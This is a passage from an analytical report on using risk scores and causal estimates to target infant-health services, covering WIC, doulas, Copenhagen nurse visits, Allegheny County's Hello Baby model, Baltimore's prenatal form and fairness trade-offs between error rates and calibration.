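*Variation in the infant health effects of the women, infants, and children* (Peet, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used the database to study WIC, the Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children. This federal programme gives food packages, nutrition advice and referrals to low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The main analysis covered the 75,842 births in UPMC hospitals, for which the team had more than 1,800 variables. About 31% of the mothers took part in WIC.

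WIC did not choose its participants by lottery, and they tend to be poorer and less healthy than other mothers, so a direct comparison of death rates would be unfair. Peet and colleagues dealt with this by using double machine learning, named for the two prediction models it needs. It works as follows:

1. One model predicts each mother's chance of enrolling in WIC from everything else on file. Subtracting the prediction from what happened leaves a remainder. A mother with a 70% chance who enrolled has a remainder of 0.3, and one with the same chance who did not enrol has −0.7.
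2. A second model predicts each infant's chance of dying from the same facts. For an infant with a predicted chance of 10%, the remainder is 0.9 if the infant died and −0.1 if it survived.
3. The analyst fits a straight line through the two sets of remainders. Its slope, β, is the estimated effect of WIC.
4. The analyst splits the births at random, fits the models on one part and calculates the remainders on another, then repeats this with different splits and averages the slopes. This stops the models from appearing accurate just because they have memorised particular births.
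5. To see who gains most, the analyst sorts births into bands by predicted risk of death and estimates the slope in each band.

The slope in step 3 comes from the formula

β = Σ(enrolment remainder × death remainder) / Σ(enrolment remainder²)

If every mother in a group had the same predicted chance of enrolling and every infant the same predicted chance of dying, β would be the death rate for enrolled mothers' infants minus the rate for the others. A negative β means that infants whose mothers enrolled unexpectedly were less likely to die than predicted. The method can adjust for thousands of variables without the analyst choosing how they combine. It cannot correct for factors missing from the records that affect both enrolment and death.

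On average, WIC had no significant effect on infant mortality (the estimate was an increase of 0.39 percentage points), but the results by risk band were very different.

| Predicted risk of death | Births | Estimated effect of WIC on deaths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 65,902 | +0.25 |
| 20–40% | 5,576 | +0.43 |
| 40–60% | 1,646 | −0.13 |
| 60–80% | 1,402 | −0.12 |
| 80–100% | 1,316 | −8.74 |

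Only the last figure is statistically significant. The other outcomes showed a similar though less extreme pattern. The estimated effect on preterm birth was close to zero in the lowest band, which held 69% of births, but WIC reduced preterm birth by an estimated 3.5 points in the second-highest band and 2.2 in the highest. Peet and colleagues conclude that WIC helps infants at greatest risk the most. They recommend using predictions to encourage eligible high-risk mothers to enrol and advise against new limits on who can join.

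### Why the 8.74-point figure is probably too large

The risk scores must overstate the probability of death, although they may still rank infants correctly. If each of the 1,316 infants in the top band had at least an 80% chance of dying, more than 1,000 of them would have died, but the whole sample had only 495 deaths.

Those 495 deaths also limit how high the death rate in the top band could have been. Even if every death had been in that band, a fall of 8.74 points would mean that WIC prevented about a fifth of the deaths among participants there. If half of the deaths had been in it, WIC would have prevented nearly two fifths. *Association of Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children* analysed about 10 million births to US mothers on Medicaid from 2011 to 2017 and found that the odds of death were 16% lower for infants whose mothers received WIC in pregnancy,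 after allowing for gestation and other factors. For the Allegheny figure to be right, WIC would have to work better for the sickest infants than it seems to work for Medicaid infants in general.

The estimates for the other bands also make the total look doubtful. About 550 mothers in the top band took part in WIC, so a fall of 8.74 percentage points would mean 48 fewer deaths. (Peet and colleagues give 43, which is 8.74% of all 495 deaths, mistaking percentage points for a percentage.) In the lowest band, the estimated rise of 0.25 points among about 19,300 participants would mean 48 extra deaths. That rise could easily be chance, and food aid is very unlikely to kill infants. But an error too small to be statistically significant in the large group would be enough to cancel the whole benefit in the small one.

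Mothers who enrol in WIC may differ from similar mothers who do not, for example in how stable their lives are or whether a relative helps them get to appointments. Peet and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When they compared participants only with mothers who qualified for WIC, the fall in the top band shrank to 6.4 points but remained significant. They also applied the method to things WIC could not have changed, such as the parents' education and the mother's obesity before pregnancy, and found no effect, as a valid method should.

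They also argue that hidden differences can have had little effect because their model predicted enrolment so well. All of their prediction models had AUCs of at least 0.86. This argument is weaker, because an accurate model can still miss a difference that matters. Accurate prediction also means that few mothers did the opposite of what the model predicted, and the estimate relies heavily on those few.

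A woman who gives birth at 23 weeks has had much less time to join WIC than one who gives birth at 40 weeks, and her baby is far more likely to die. This can make WIC look protective even if it does nothing. Suppose that WIC has no effect, and that half of the infants in the top band were born at 23 weeks and half at 27. At 23 weeks, 30% of the mothers had enrolled and 40% of the infants die. At 27 weeks, 50% of the mothers had enrolled and 8% of the infants die. The death rate is then 20% for infants of enrolled mothers and 27% for the others. Timing alone produces this 7-point gap, which is almost as large as the published effect.

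Peet and colleagues included gestation in their models of infant death, which should remove most of this bias. Some would remain if the models did not distinguish finely between very early births, when a week or two makes a large difference to survival. The checks on education and obesity could not detect this problem, because neither depends on when the baby arrives. The preterm birth models had to leave gestation out, so their results are not adjusted for it. The definition of participation also includes the period after the birth. If the data counted any mothers who enrolled then, the benefit would be exaggerated further, because a mother whose baby dies on the first day is less likely to join.

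The pattern across the risk bands also looks more like bias than a benefit. Better food and advice would probably help infants at fairly high risk somewhat and those at the highest risk more, but the estimated effect is almost zero up to the fourth band and very large in the fifth, which probably contains many extremely premature infants.

Even if the result is right, an agency could not easily use it to choose pregnant women for WIC. The model used length of gestation to place infants in the top band, and that is known only at birth.

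### Doulas

The same team applied the method to doulas, trained companions who give women practical, emotional and informational support around birth. Peet, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *The infant health effects of doulas*, found that doulas reduced the risk of poor infant outcomes on average and that the benefit grew with the predicted risk. They compared several ways of allocating doulas and found that using the risk predictions made the service far more cost-effective.

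The doula study is closer than the WIC study to a home visiting agency's decision, because doulas are scarce and someone has to choose who gets one. It has a similar weakness, since a woman who delivers very early may not have met the doula she would have had at 38 weeks. Science News' *Doula care may lead to fewer C-sections or preterm births* describes a different study, which found a 29% lower risk of preterm birth with a doula but whose researchers said they could not match women by when in pregnancy they had used one. In another study, reported in Contemporary OB/GYN (2025), women with doulas were more likely to breastfeed exclusively and to attend a check-up after the birth, but doula care had no significant link to other newborn outcomes.

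Neither of the Allegheny papers estimates the effect of nurse visits, although the database records who took part in Nurse-Family Partnership. Peet told Irving, who wrote about the project for RAND, that every service the team studied worked better the earlier it started. That may be true, but women who start early may also be more organised or in closer touch with their doctors, which could explain some of the apparent benefit. Starting early also makes targeting harder, because the risk of death is hardest to predict early in pregnancy.

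### Matching nurses to children in Copenhagen

The clearest sign that high-risk children gain more from nurse visits comes from an experiment that the Danish health authorities ran in Copenhagen between 1959 and 1967. Every family there was offered visits in the baby's first year, about 13 on average, but children born on the first three days of any month could have visits until the age of three. *Optimal Treatment Allocation under Constraints* (Johansen, 2024) cites an analysis by Baker and colleagues which found that the longer programme improved health later in life, and that children with low birth weight gained much more than the average child. The extra visits came after the first birthday, so they could not have affected infant mortality.

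Johansen used the same programme's records to study another possible improvement, changing which nurse visits which child without changing the number of visits. Within a district, nurses and children were matched almost at random, so differences in how the children fared could show differences between the nurses. He linked computer-transcribed copies of the nurses' handwritten notes on 92,902 children to later records of education and earnings. Most of the analysis covers 75,318 children.

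He first estimated how each child would have done with each nurse, using a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees that estimates the effects of a treatment instead of just predicting an outcome. He then looked for the assignment that would

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is the estimated outcome for child i with nurse j, and Dᵢⱼ is 1 if that nurse visits that child and 0 if not. Each child must have exactly one nurse, and no nurse may have more than a fixed number of children.

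The assignment with the highest total gain may not give each child the nurse who would help that child most. Suppose nurse A would improve child 1's outcome by 5 points and child 2's by 3, while nurse B would improve child 1's by 4 and child 2's by nothing. Sending nurse A to child 1 and nurse B to child 2 gives a total gain of 5 points. Swapping the nurses gives 7, even though child 1 would do better with nurse A. With tens of thousands of children, there are far too many combinations to check. Johansen proved that the problem is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem on a network, which a computer can solve exactly and fairly fast. He also gives a version that leaves no child worse off than with the original nurse.

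Johansen estimates that the best assignment would have raised the children's average earnings as adults by about $1,815 a year, or 4%, and their time in education by about two months. Gains like these tend to shrink in practice, because an algorithm that picks the highest estimates also picks some that are high only by chance. The study cannot show whether better matches would have prevented deaths, because Johansen linked the records using personal numbers that Denmark introduced in 1968, and children who had died before then are missing from his data. A US programme could use the same approach to get more from its existing staff, by considering which nurse suits each family as well as which families to enrol, though it would need many years of records to estimate the best matches.

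Other evidence on local services gives less support to the idea that high-risk families gain most. South Carolina's trial found no benefit even among the mothers classed as most vulnerable. Alabama ran a pilot programme to reduce infant mortality in selected counties, and *Unequal gains* compared those counties with the rest of the state. Policies for Action, a research programme that summarised the results, reports that infant mortality fell among white married mothers, rose among Black married mothers and did not change significantly among single mothers of any race. The rise among Black married mothers could be chance, because dividing the deaths in a few counties by race and marital status leaves small groups. But if the pilot helped anyone, it seems to have helped white married mothers, who were at lower risk.

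### Risk against benefit in other services

Studies of other services can compare the two kinds of ranking more directly, because their outcomes are common enough for a trial to measure who gained. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools.

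In each trial, researchers used the control group to predict how badly each person would do without help, then estimated how much the treatment had helped people at each level of risk. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average. But gains varied widely among people with the same risk, so an agency could not reliably tell from the risk score how much a particular person would gain.

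Sharma and Wilder next compared choosing the people with the highest risk with choosing the same number of people with the highest predicted gain. Choosing by gain was substantially better if the model could predict gains accurately. To test this, they had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no agency could do. In most of the trials, the facts collected before treatment were not enough to predict who would gain.

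Two other findings favour ranking by benefit. To imitate ordinary records, in which people are not assigned at random, Sharma and Wilder deleted some of the treated people who had gained most and some of the untreated people who would have gained least. Ranking by the benefits estimated from the remaining data was still often better than ranking by risk, provided that the estimates had been accurate before the deletions. Ranking by benefit also usually remained better when they gave more weight to the welfare of people at high risk. So wanting to help the worst-off does not by itself justify ranking by risk, because the service may barely help many of them.

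*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes similar evidence from unemployment services. A model by Black and colleagues predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefit, and it did so better than earlier models in other states. But the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the service helped, so a more accurate risk score would not have made the service more effective.

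The same review also gives arguments for ranking by risk. Some services have strong moral reasons to put the people in greatest need first, even if others would gain more. Risk is also much easier to estimate, since an agency needs only past records, not a trial. And a benefit score can repeat a programme's past failures. If Spanish-speaking families gained little from past visits because the nurses spoke only English, the score would rank those families low, when the better response would be to hire nurses who speak Spanish.

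The practical argument for targeting by risk is especially strong for infant deaths, because no one has the data to rank families by how much they would benefit. A study needs about 140,000 families to detect an average fall of a fifth. It would need about 560,000 to detect that the higher-risk half gained more than the lower-risk half by a margin as large as that average effect. That is more than seven times the number the US federal programme serves in a year. Estimating a separate benefit for each family would take far more families.

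An agency without such a trial can bring its score closer to predicting benefit by changing the outcome it predicts. It could leave out infants who never went home from hospital, as Milwaukee did, and fit the model only to deaths that a visitor might prevent. This still assumes that visits prevent a similar share of these deaths in every family, but that is more plausible than assuming it for all infant deaths. The model would have fewer deaths to learn from, however, so a single county would need to use one fitted to national data.

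## Reports on risk scores in use

Since September 2020, the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to decide which families with newborns to contact first. Its programme, Hello Baby, is the best-documented real use of an approach that the earlier studies only simulated. However, the model predicts foster care placement rather than death, and the highest-risk families mostly get social workers and peer counsellors rather than nurses.

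Allegheny County DHS started Hello Baby after reviewing deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect between 2009 and 2016. According to its *Hello Baby Update* (2023), almost 80% involved children under three, and in about half, nobody had reported the family to child protection beforehand. A service that waits for a report would have missed those families. Voluntary services were also missing most of them. Only 15% of the roughly 13,100 children born in the county each year received any prevention service, and most children in home visiting programmes did not come from families with high or complex needs.

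### From the hospital to the doorstep

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, describe how the model they built fits into the service:

1. After the birth, hospital staff tell the parents about Hello Baby and explain that the county will use its records on the family to decide what to offer them, unless they object.
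2. When the birth record reaches DHS, staff mail the family a postcard with the same information and a deadline.
3. The parents have 20 days to opt out online or by phone. Those who opt out can still ask for services.
4. DHS runs the model every week on births whose deadline has passed, which is about six weeks after each birth. Scores go from 1 to 20, with a twentieth of births at each score.
5. DHS sends the names and contact details of higher-scoring families to community organisations but does not tell them the scores.
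6. An outreach worker contacts the family, which decides whether to enrol.

The score places each family in one of three tiers. Everyone in the Universal tier can use a website, a phone line and a texting service staffed by volunteers. Families in the Family Support tier hear from one of the county's neighbourhood Family Centers, which offer home visits, parenting support and help with childcare. Families in the Priority tier are offered a two-person team, usually a peer counsellor and a social worker, until the child turns three. The team can also arrange emergency help with rent or childcare. Hospital staff can refer families directly, and any family can ask for help.

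DHS has since changed the cut-offs. At first, the Priority tier took the 5% of births with the highest scores and the Family Support tier took the next 25%. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, citing a 2024 federal profile, reports that the Priority tier had come to cover scores of 19 and 20 and the Family Support tier 17 and 18. DHS had found that families scoring 19 resembled those scoring 20. The change doubled the Priority tier's share of births to 10% but cut the two tiers' combined share from 30% to 20%.

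The model runs at six weeks, too late to prevent most infant deaths. Neonatal deaths, which make up two thirds of infant deaths nationally, have all happened by then. Some sleep-related deaths in the second month will also happen before anyone has called the family.

Child protection often reaches these families first as well. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024) gives early figures from the programme's evaluators on the first event recorded after each 2021 birth. The table leaves out 313 births that were in none of the three tiers.

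| First event after birth | Priority | Family Support | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Baby | 115 (23%) | 836 (36%) | 98 (1%) |
| Child protection investigation | 177 (36%) | 276 (12%) | 140 (2%) |
| Foster care placement | 16 (3%) | 1 (0%) | 0 |
| Neither service | 187 (38%) | 1,233 (53%) | 8,670 (97%) |
| Births | 495 | 2,346 | 8,908 |

In the Priority tier, child protection reached 193 babies before Hello Baby did, and Hello Baby reached 115 first. This is partly because the Priority service was still a pilot in 2021, in an area with about a quarter of the county's population. But half of the investigations that came first began within two weeks of the birth, before the model could have run. Where Hello Baby came first, the median delay was 28 days, which is shorter than six weeks probably because hospital staff had referred some of the families themselves.

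In autumn 2023 DHS added a second version of the model that does not need the birth record. When a hospital refers a family, DHS can now score the family immediately and send them to the right provider. This shortens the delay only for families hospital staff have already noticed. The 2023 update does not give the new version's accuracy.

### Why the model predicts foster care placement

The model predicts whether child protective services will remove a child from home and place it in foster care before its third birthday. It is a logistic regression fitted by a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights, the b's, that minimise

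prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃| + …)

The second term penalises large weights, so a fact that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ removes more facts, and the team chose the value that worked best on births held back from the fitting. They started with 459 facts about each child and its parents and ended with 59. The 59 include birth weight, the mother's age and education, smoking, earlier child welfare reports, court cases and stays in homeless shelters. The team excluded race, which had added no predictive power, and mental health records, because the county holds them only for people on Medicaid. Random forests and boosted trees were barely more accurate.

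Vaithianathan and colleagues considered several outcomes, including reports to child protection, opened cases and removals for physical abuse alone. They chose removal for any reason because it best separated high-risk from low-risk families and because early help might prevent it. Removal also requires a court's involvement, so it does not depend only on the agency's judgement. Removal is still a proxy outcome, and any bias in whom agencies report and investigate can affect the score.

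Deaths were too rare to fit a model to. Among the 52,520 children born in the county from 2012 to 2015, there were 952 removals before age three but only 84 deaths between 28 days and one year. A model fitted to 84 deaths with 459 candidate facts would have picked up many chance patterns. The team left children who died before age three out of the fitting data, since a child who has died can no longer be removed. The model was therefore not fitted to any infant deaths, although an ethical review published by Allegheny County (2020) described the families the model was meant to find as those at elevated risk of maltreatment or post-neonatal death.

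### How many deaths fall among flagged families

The model predicts its own outcome very well. The team tested it on 13,155 births that they had not used to fit it, keeping siblings together in one set or the other. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, their 2025 validation paper, reports an AUC of 0.93. Of the children in the top 5% of scores, 19.9% went into foster care before age three, and they made up 54.1% of all the children who did. Precision is therefore 19.9% and recall 54.1%. (The paper's abstract has these two labels the wrong way round.)

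Post-neonatal infant deaths were also 4.47 times as common among children with the top 5% of scores as among the rest (95% confidence interval 2.60 to 7.70). The table uses the tiers as they stood in 2020, and its death counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Tier | Births, 2012–2015 | Removed before age three | Post-neonatal deaths per 1,000 | Post-neonatal deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
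| Priority | 2,626 | 20.0% | 6.1 | 16 |
| Family Support | 13,130 | 3.2% | 3.7 | 49 |
| Universal | 36,764 | under 0.1% | 0.5 | 19 |

The Priority tier included about 16 of the 84 deaths (19%), much less than its 54% share of removals. That is one death for about every 164 families in the tier, or four a year across the county. The Family Support tier had three times as many deaths because it had five times as many babies. Together, the two tiers included 30% of births and about 77% of post-neonatal deaths.

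Allegheny County's removal model did well for a model that was not designed to predict deaths. Post-neonatal deaths were almost four times as common in its top 5% as on average, compared with about five times as common among the roughly 9% of births that Saravanou and colleagues' national birth certificate model flagged. The removal model may also be better at finding the deaths a home visitor could prevent, since it relies more on the family's circumstances and less on the baby's health. High-scoring children were 5.5 times as likely as others to die, or nearly die, from violence, accidents or maltreatment, but only 3.5 times as likely to die of any cause.

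These relative risks use all 52,520 births, including the 39,365 used to fit the model, which can make a model look better than it is. This probably has little effect on the infant death figures, because the children who died were not used in the fitting. The small number of deaths is a larger source of uncertainty, since 16 could easily have been 10 or 22 by chance.

The team also compared the score with simpler ways of choosing a similar number of families, including picking Medicaid families at random and picking all mothers aged 19 or under. The death counts below are again calculated from the published relative risks.

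| Rule | Families | Relative risk of removal | Relative risk of post-neonatal death (95% confidence interval) | Post-neonatal deaths among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 2,626 | 22.2 | 4.5 (2.6 to 7.7) | 16 |
| Medicaid families at random | 2,719 | 3.1 | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.4) | 9 |
| Teenage mothers | 2,285 | 3.6 | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.8) | 8 |
| Any families at random | 2,626 | 1.0 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.5) | 4 |

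The validation paper concludes that the score could be seven times as cost-effective as a poverty indicator when places are limited, but that ratio applies to removals. The score identified about twice as many post-neonatal deaths as either simple rule, a difference of seven or eight deaths over four years. The 2020 report marks the score's statistically significant advantages over the simpler rules, but it does not mark this one or the advantage for deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents and maltreatment.

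The simple rules were also weak comparisons, because no agency fills its places by drawing Medicaid families at random. Nurse-Family Partnership and Milwaukee's health department, for instance, each used several criteria, but the team tested no combined rule of this kind. Since 2,322 of the 2,626 Priority families were on Medicaid, the score mainly ranked families within the group that a poverty rule would have selected.

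### Who enrolled

Between September 2020 and June 2023, Allegheny County DHS counted 30,682 births, of which the model placed 6,218 in the two higher tiers. About 2,355 families enrolled, or 37.9% of that number. Of these, 325 enrolled with a Priority provider and 2,030 with Family Centers. The Priority service started slowly because it launched in one part of the county during the pandemic, when home visits stopped and staff worked by text and phone. The DHS *Hello Baby* page gives a goal of 130 families for the service's first year.

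*Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports that by 2023 outreach staff had reached 79% of Priority families and 66% of Family Support families. Of the families reached, 41% and 22%, respectively, enrolled. Of those who enrolled, 36% and 30% used further services, mainly case management and help with basic needs. The table applies these rates to 1,000 flagged families in each tier.

| Stage | Priority | Family Support |
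|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reached by outreach staff | 790 | 660 |
| Enrolled | 324 | 145 |
| Used further services | 117 | 44 |

About a third of the highest-risk families enrolled, slightly above the county's goal of 30%, and about one in eight used much of the service. DHS's overall figure of 37.9% is higher than the evaluators' figure for either tier, partly because DHS included some families who had asked for help themselves. Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that another 1,830 high-risk families enrolled in the year to June 2025 and that 3,166 families were active. The model would flag about 2,400 newborns a year, so 1,830 would mean that about three quarters of flagged families enrolled, which is hard to believe unless the count includes families who came by other routes or had older babies.

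With these shares, the programme could prevent few deaths. If Priority families have four post-neonatal deaths a year and a third of them enrol, about 1.3 of the deaths occur in enrolled families. Family Support families have about 12 a year, of which 1.8 occur in enrolled families. If the service prevented one in five of these deaths, the county would save about three infants every five years. The number would be lower if the families who enrol are at less risk than those who do not, or if some deaths come before the first contact.

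The validation paper cites studies in which families at high risk were less likely to enrol in voluntary parenting programmes or to complete them. One of these studies looked at a nurse home visiting service open to everyone. But Hello Baby was more likely to reach Priority families than Family Support families, and Priority families were more likely to enrol. The Priority service offered help with rent and childcare as well as advice, and its staff were paid to keep trying to reach families. DHS staff say that nappies and formula are the best way to start a conversation. One outreach worker told DHS that she sends a text message first and makes up to five attempts to reach each mother.

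Persistence seems to matter, because failing to reach a family is different from being refused. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby Implementation Guide* (2022) told Family Center staff to leave a welcome bag after three failed attempts and record the family as "Not Interested". The addresses and phone numbers in the county's records were often out of date, so staff had probably never reached some of the families in that category.

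DHS moved first contact to a central team of outreach specialists in 2022. Enrolment among referred families was 23.7% from November 2021 to May 2022 and 37.1% from June to December 2022. The central team probably helped, but at about the same time the programme was expanding to the whole county and DHS began offering gift cards to families who signed up in hospital. Lysy also dates the central team's start to August, two months after the second period begins.

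### Fewer investigations but no clear change in placements

The county hired the Urban Institute and Chapin Hall, two US research organisations, to evaluate the programme. Their outcome study compared all babies born in the county after the launch, whether or not their families enrolled, with all babies born there before it. The study had no control group because DHS offered the service to everyone who qualified.

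*Infants, Risk, and Well-Being* (Society for Social Work and Research, 2026) lists the study's three outcomes, each within a year of birth: a first maltreatment investigation, a first investigation that confirmed maltreatment, and a first foster care placement. Deaths were not an outcome, and with about 12,000 births and roughly 20 post-neonatal deaths a year, the study could not have detected a plausible effect on them.

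The statistical method follows each baby through successive periods of the first year. In each period it estimates

h(t) = (babies with a first event in period t) / (babies with no event before period t)

and tests whether h(t) is lower for babies born since the launch, after allowing for their characteristics and for the trend before it. Including every baby protects the comparison from the bias that arises when only willing families enrol.

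Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, found that investigations and confirmed investigations had fallen, and that chance was a very unlikely explanation (P < .0021 for each). Placements had not fallen. Huhr and colleagues call the result strong evidence of an effect but say the improvement must last several years before anyone can make a firmer causal claim.

That caution is right, and the evidence of causation is weaker than their summary suggests. The programme began in the first year of the pandemic, when fewer people outside the family saw a new baby. In 2023, DHS also began offering families under investigation help such as transport and in-home support without first opening a case. Comparing one county with its own past cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of Hello Baby.

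The number of families who enrolled also limits how large the effect could be. In the 2021 figures, 27% of the investigations that came before any other event involved Priority families and 42% involved Family Support families. If a third of the first group and 15% of the second had enrolled, and enrolment had halved their chance of being investigated, the county's total would have fallen by about 8%. The actual limit is lower, since half of these investigations began within two weeks of the birth. A larger fall would need another explanation, such as hospital staff sending families to Hello Baby when they would previously have called child protection. Hospitals already refer babies exposed to drugs or alcohol directly to the Priority providers. That change would be useful, but it does not depend on the risk score.

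However, visitors must by law report abuse or neglect that they see, so a programme that sends more of them into homes could easily have raised the number of investigations. Any increase was evidently too small to offset whatever was reducing investigations.

The lack of any clear change in placements is harder to dismiss, since placement is the outcome that the model predicts and the programme set out to reduce. Placements are rarer than investigations, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Many also happen soon after birth, at a median of two days among the 17 babies born in 2021 whose first recorded event was a placement. Even so, in its 2025 budget plan the county lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives it credits with recent progress in reducing placements, although its own evaluators did not find that effect.

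The federal grant that paid for the programme's first five years ended in September 2024. The state now funds the programme through its child welfare budget.

### New Zealand's unused model

Hello Baby's developers had already built a similar model in New Zealand. In 2013, Vaithianathan and others fitted a logistic regression to the records of children in the public benefit system to predict which of them child protection would confirm as maltreated. A later study found that the same kind of score also identified children at higher risk of injury and death. These prediction results were much like Allegheny County's, but New Zealand never put the model into use, so they don't show whether families accept a service offered because of a score or whether the service then helps them.

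Vaithianathan and colleagues note in their account of Hello Baby that most of the children in an intensive home visiting programme in New Zealand did not come from the families that the model ranked as riskiest. They argue that staff tend to fill their places with families who are easy to engage. Allegheny County had found much the same in its own home visiting programmes. A risk score can counter this tendency by giving outreach workers a list of families to start from, but only if the agency keeps paying them to pursue those who do not answer.

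Allegheny County's approach could spread to places with fewer records. *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk* (Wiseman 2024) reports that the model also worked when researchers tried it on California's birth records. Birth certificates are similar across the United States, so another county could run a version without building a data warehouse like Allegheny's, though it would still lack Allegheny's Family Centers and Priority teams.

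### Baltimore's prenatal form

Baltimore uses a much simpler tool before birth. Maryland requires health care providers to complete a prenatal risk assessment for every pregnant patient on Medicaid. Staff are supposed to fill in the form at the first prenatal visit and again if the woman's risk changes. They send it to the city's central intake service, which forwards it to her health insurer and refers her to services such as home visiting, food aid or a free crib. Unlike Hello Baby's score, a form completed early in pregnancy can therefore lead to a home visit early enough to affect whether the baby is born prematurely.

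Baltimore's infant mortality rate was among the worst in the United States in 2009, when 128 babies died. By 2017 the rate had fallen by 36%, according to ideas42's *Improving Prenatal Risk Assessment* (2019). ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural science to public services, worked on the prenatal risk assessment form with the city's infant mortality campaign, B'more for Healthy Babies. The campaign also included many other things, such as safe sleep education, so the fall cannot be credited to the form.

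The city health department also found that women on medical assistance without a form were about five times as likely to lose the baby, before or after birth, as women with one. ideas42 says a key reason is that the form connects women to services. The difference does not show this, because the women without forms differed from the others in ways that affect the risk. Some had little or no prenatal care, some joined Medicaid late in pregnancy, and others lost the baby before anyone could fill in a form.

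That last group alone could account for the whole difference. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 pregnant women have a form and 1% of them lose the baby. Of the 350 without a form, 14 lose the baby before their first prenatal visit, and 1% of the other 336, about three women, lose it later. The rate without a form is then 17 out of 350, or about 5%, which is five times the rate with a form even though the form has no effect in this example. The estimate of food aid's benefit in Allegheny County had a similar timing problem.

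The form also depends on busy staff remembering to fill it in. The health department estimated that providers completed it for about 65% of eligible patients between 2012 and 2015. In interviews with ideas42, staff said they did not see how the form helped individual patients and saw their job as providing care rather than doing paperwork. Specialists who treat complicated pregnancies assumed that the woman's regular clinic had already sent one. Some staff worried that a form might cause trouble for undocumented women. A score calculated from existing records does not depend on staff completing a form, but it can miss families who have moved away or never appeared in the files.

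In 2018, ideas42 ran a randomised trial of ways to get more forms completed. The city identified 49 prenatal care offices, and the researchers assigned some of them to receive a package of reminders. Each package had reports comparing the office's number of forms with that of similar offices, a checklist, stories from patients and staff, and a website with advice. The researchers then compared how much the number of forms had changed in each group from the same six months of 2017.

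Both groups sent in far more forms, together more than double the 2017 total. The offices that received the package improved slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. By chance, every specialist office was in the group that got the package, which probably made the package look less effective. Many offices also said they had never seen the reports. Something else had raised the number of forms across the city, but it could not be identified from the trial.

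ideas42 could not find out whether the additional forms led to healthier births. The city did not know how many women on medical assistance were pregnant, because the state and the insurers held those records. It therefore could not calculate the share of women who had a form after the trial, or compare what happened to their babies.

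## Audits of how errors fall by race and income

Overall measures such as AUC and recall can hide that a score works well for most families and badly for some, so auditors calculate them separately for each group. Black infants in the United States die at about two and a half times the rate of white infants, and with a gap that large, no realistic score can treat the two groups equally in every respect.

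### Three kinds of unfairness

A score can be unfair to a group in three ways:

- Its error rates can differ between groups. It might miss more of the deaths in one group (lower recall), or flag more of the infants who survive (a higher false alarm rate).
- Its predicted probabilities can be more accurate for one group than for another. If infants with a predicted risk of 2% die 2% of the time in one group and 4% of the time in another, the score understates the danger to the second group. A score is calibrated if a given predicted risk means the same actual risk in every group. Comparing precision between groups is a rough check of this.
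- The outcome it predicts can be a biased proxy. If an agency records harm more readily in some families than in others, the model learns the agency's habits along with the harm.

Suppose a score flags half of the infants who die in each of two groups, and 5% of the infants it flags in each group die. The groups differ only in their death rates, which are 10 per 1,000 births in group A and 4 per 1,000 in group B.

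| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Infant deaths | 100 | 40 |
| Births flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Deaths among flagged births | 50 | 20 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 5% | 5% |
| False alarms among survivors | 950 of 9,900 (9.6%) | 380 of 9,960 (3.8%) |

A surviving infant in group A is two and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. To lower group A's false alarm rate to group B's 3.8%, the agency would have to cut its false alarms in group A from 950 to about 380. At the same precision, it would then flag only 400 births in group A, including 20 of the 100 infants who die, so recall would be 20% in group A and 50% in group B. If the score could still identify 50 of the deaths in group A with only 380 false alarms, its precision there would be about 12%, and a flagged infant in group A would have more than twice the risk of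 a flagged infant in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula behind this result, here in the terms used above:

false alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If a score has the same precision and recall in two groups with different base rates, its false alarm rates must differ. Chouldechova was examining a dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. The score's developer replied that high-scoring defendants in both groups were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

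Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. A score can be calibrated and have balanced errors only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting both fairness criteria only if one of those two conditions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a paper form or a caseworker's judgement.

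An agency therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers cases where a high score brings a penalty, such as a longer prison sentence. In home visiting, a false alarm usually means a family gets an offer it did not need. Failing to flag a family whose infant later dies is worse, and Vaithianathan and colleagues also consider missed families the more serious mistake for Hello Baby.

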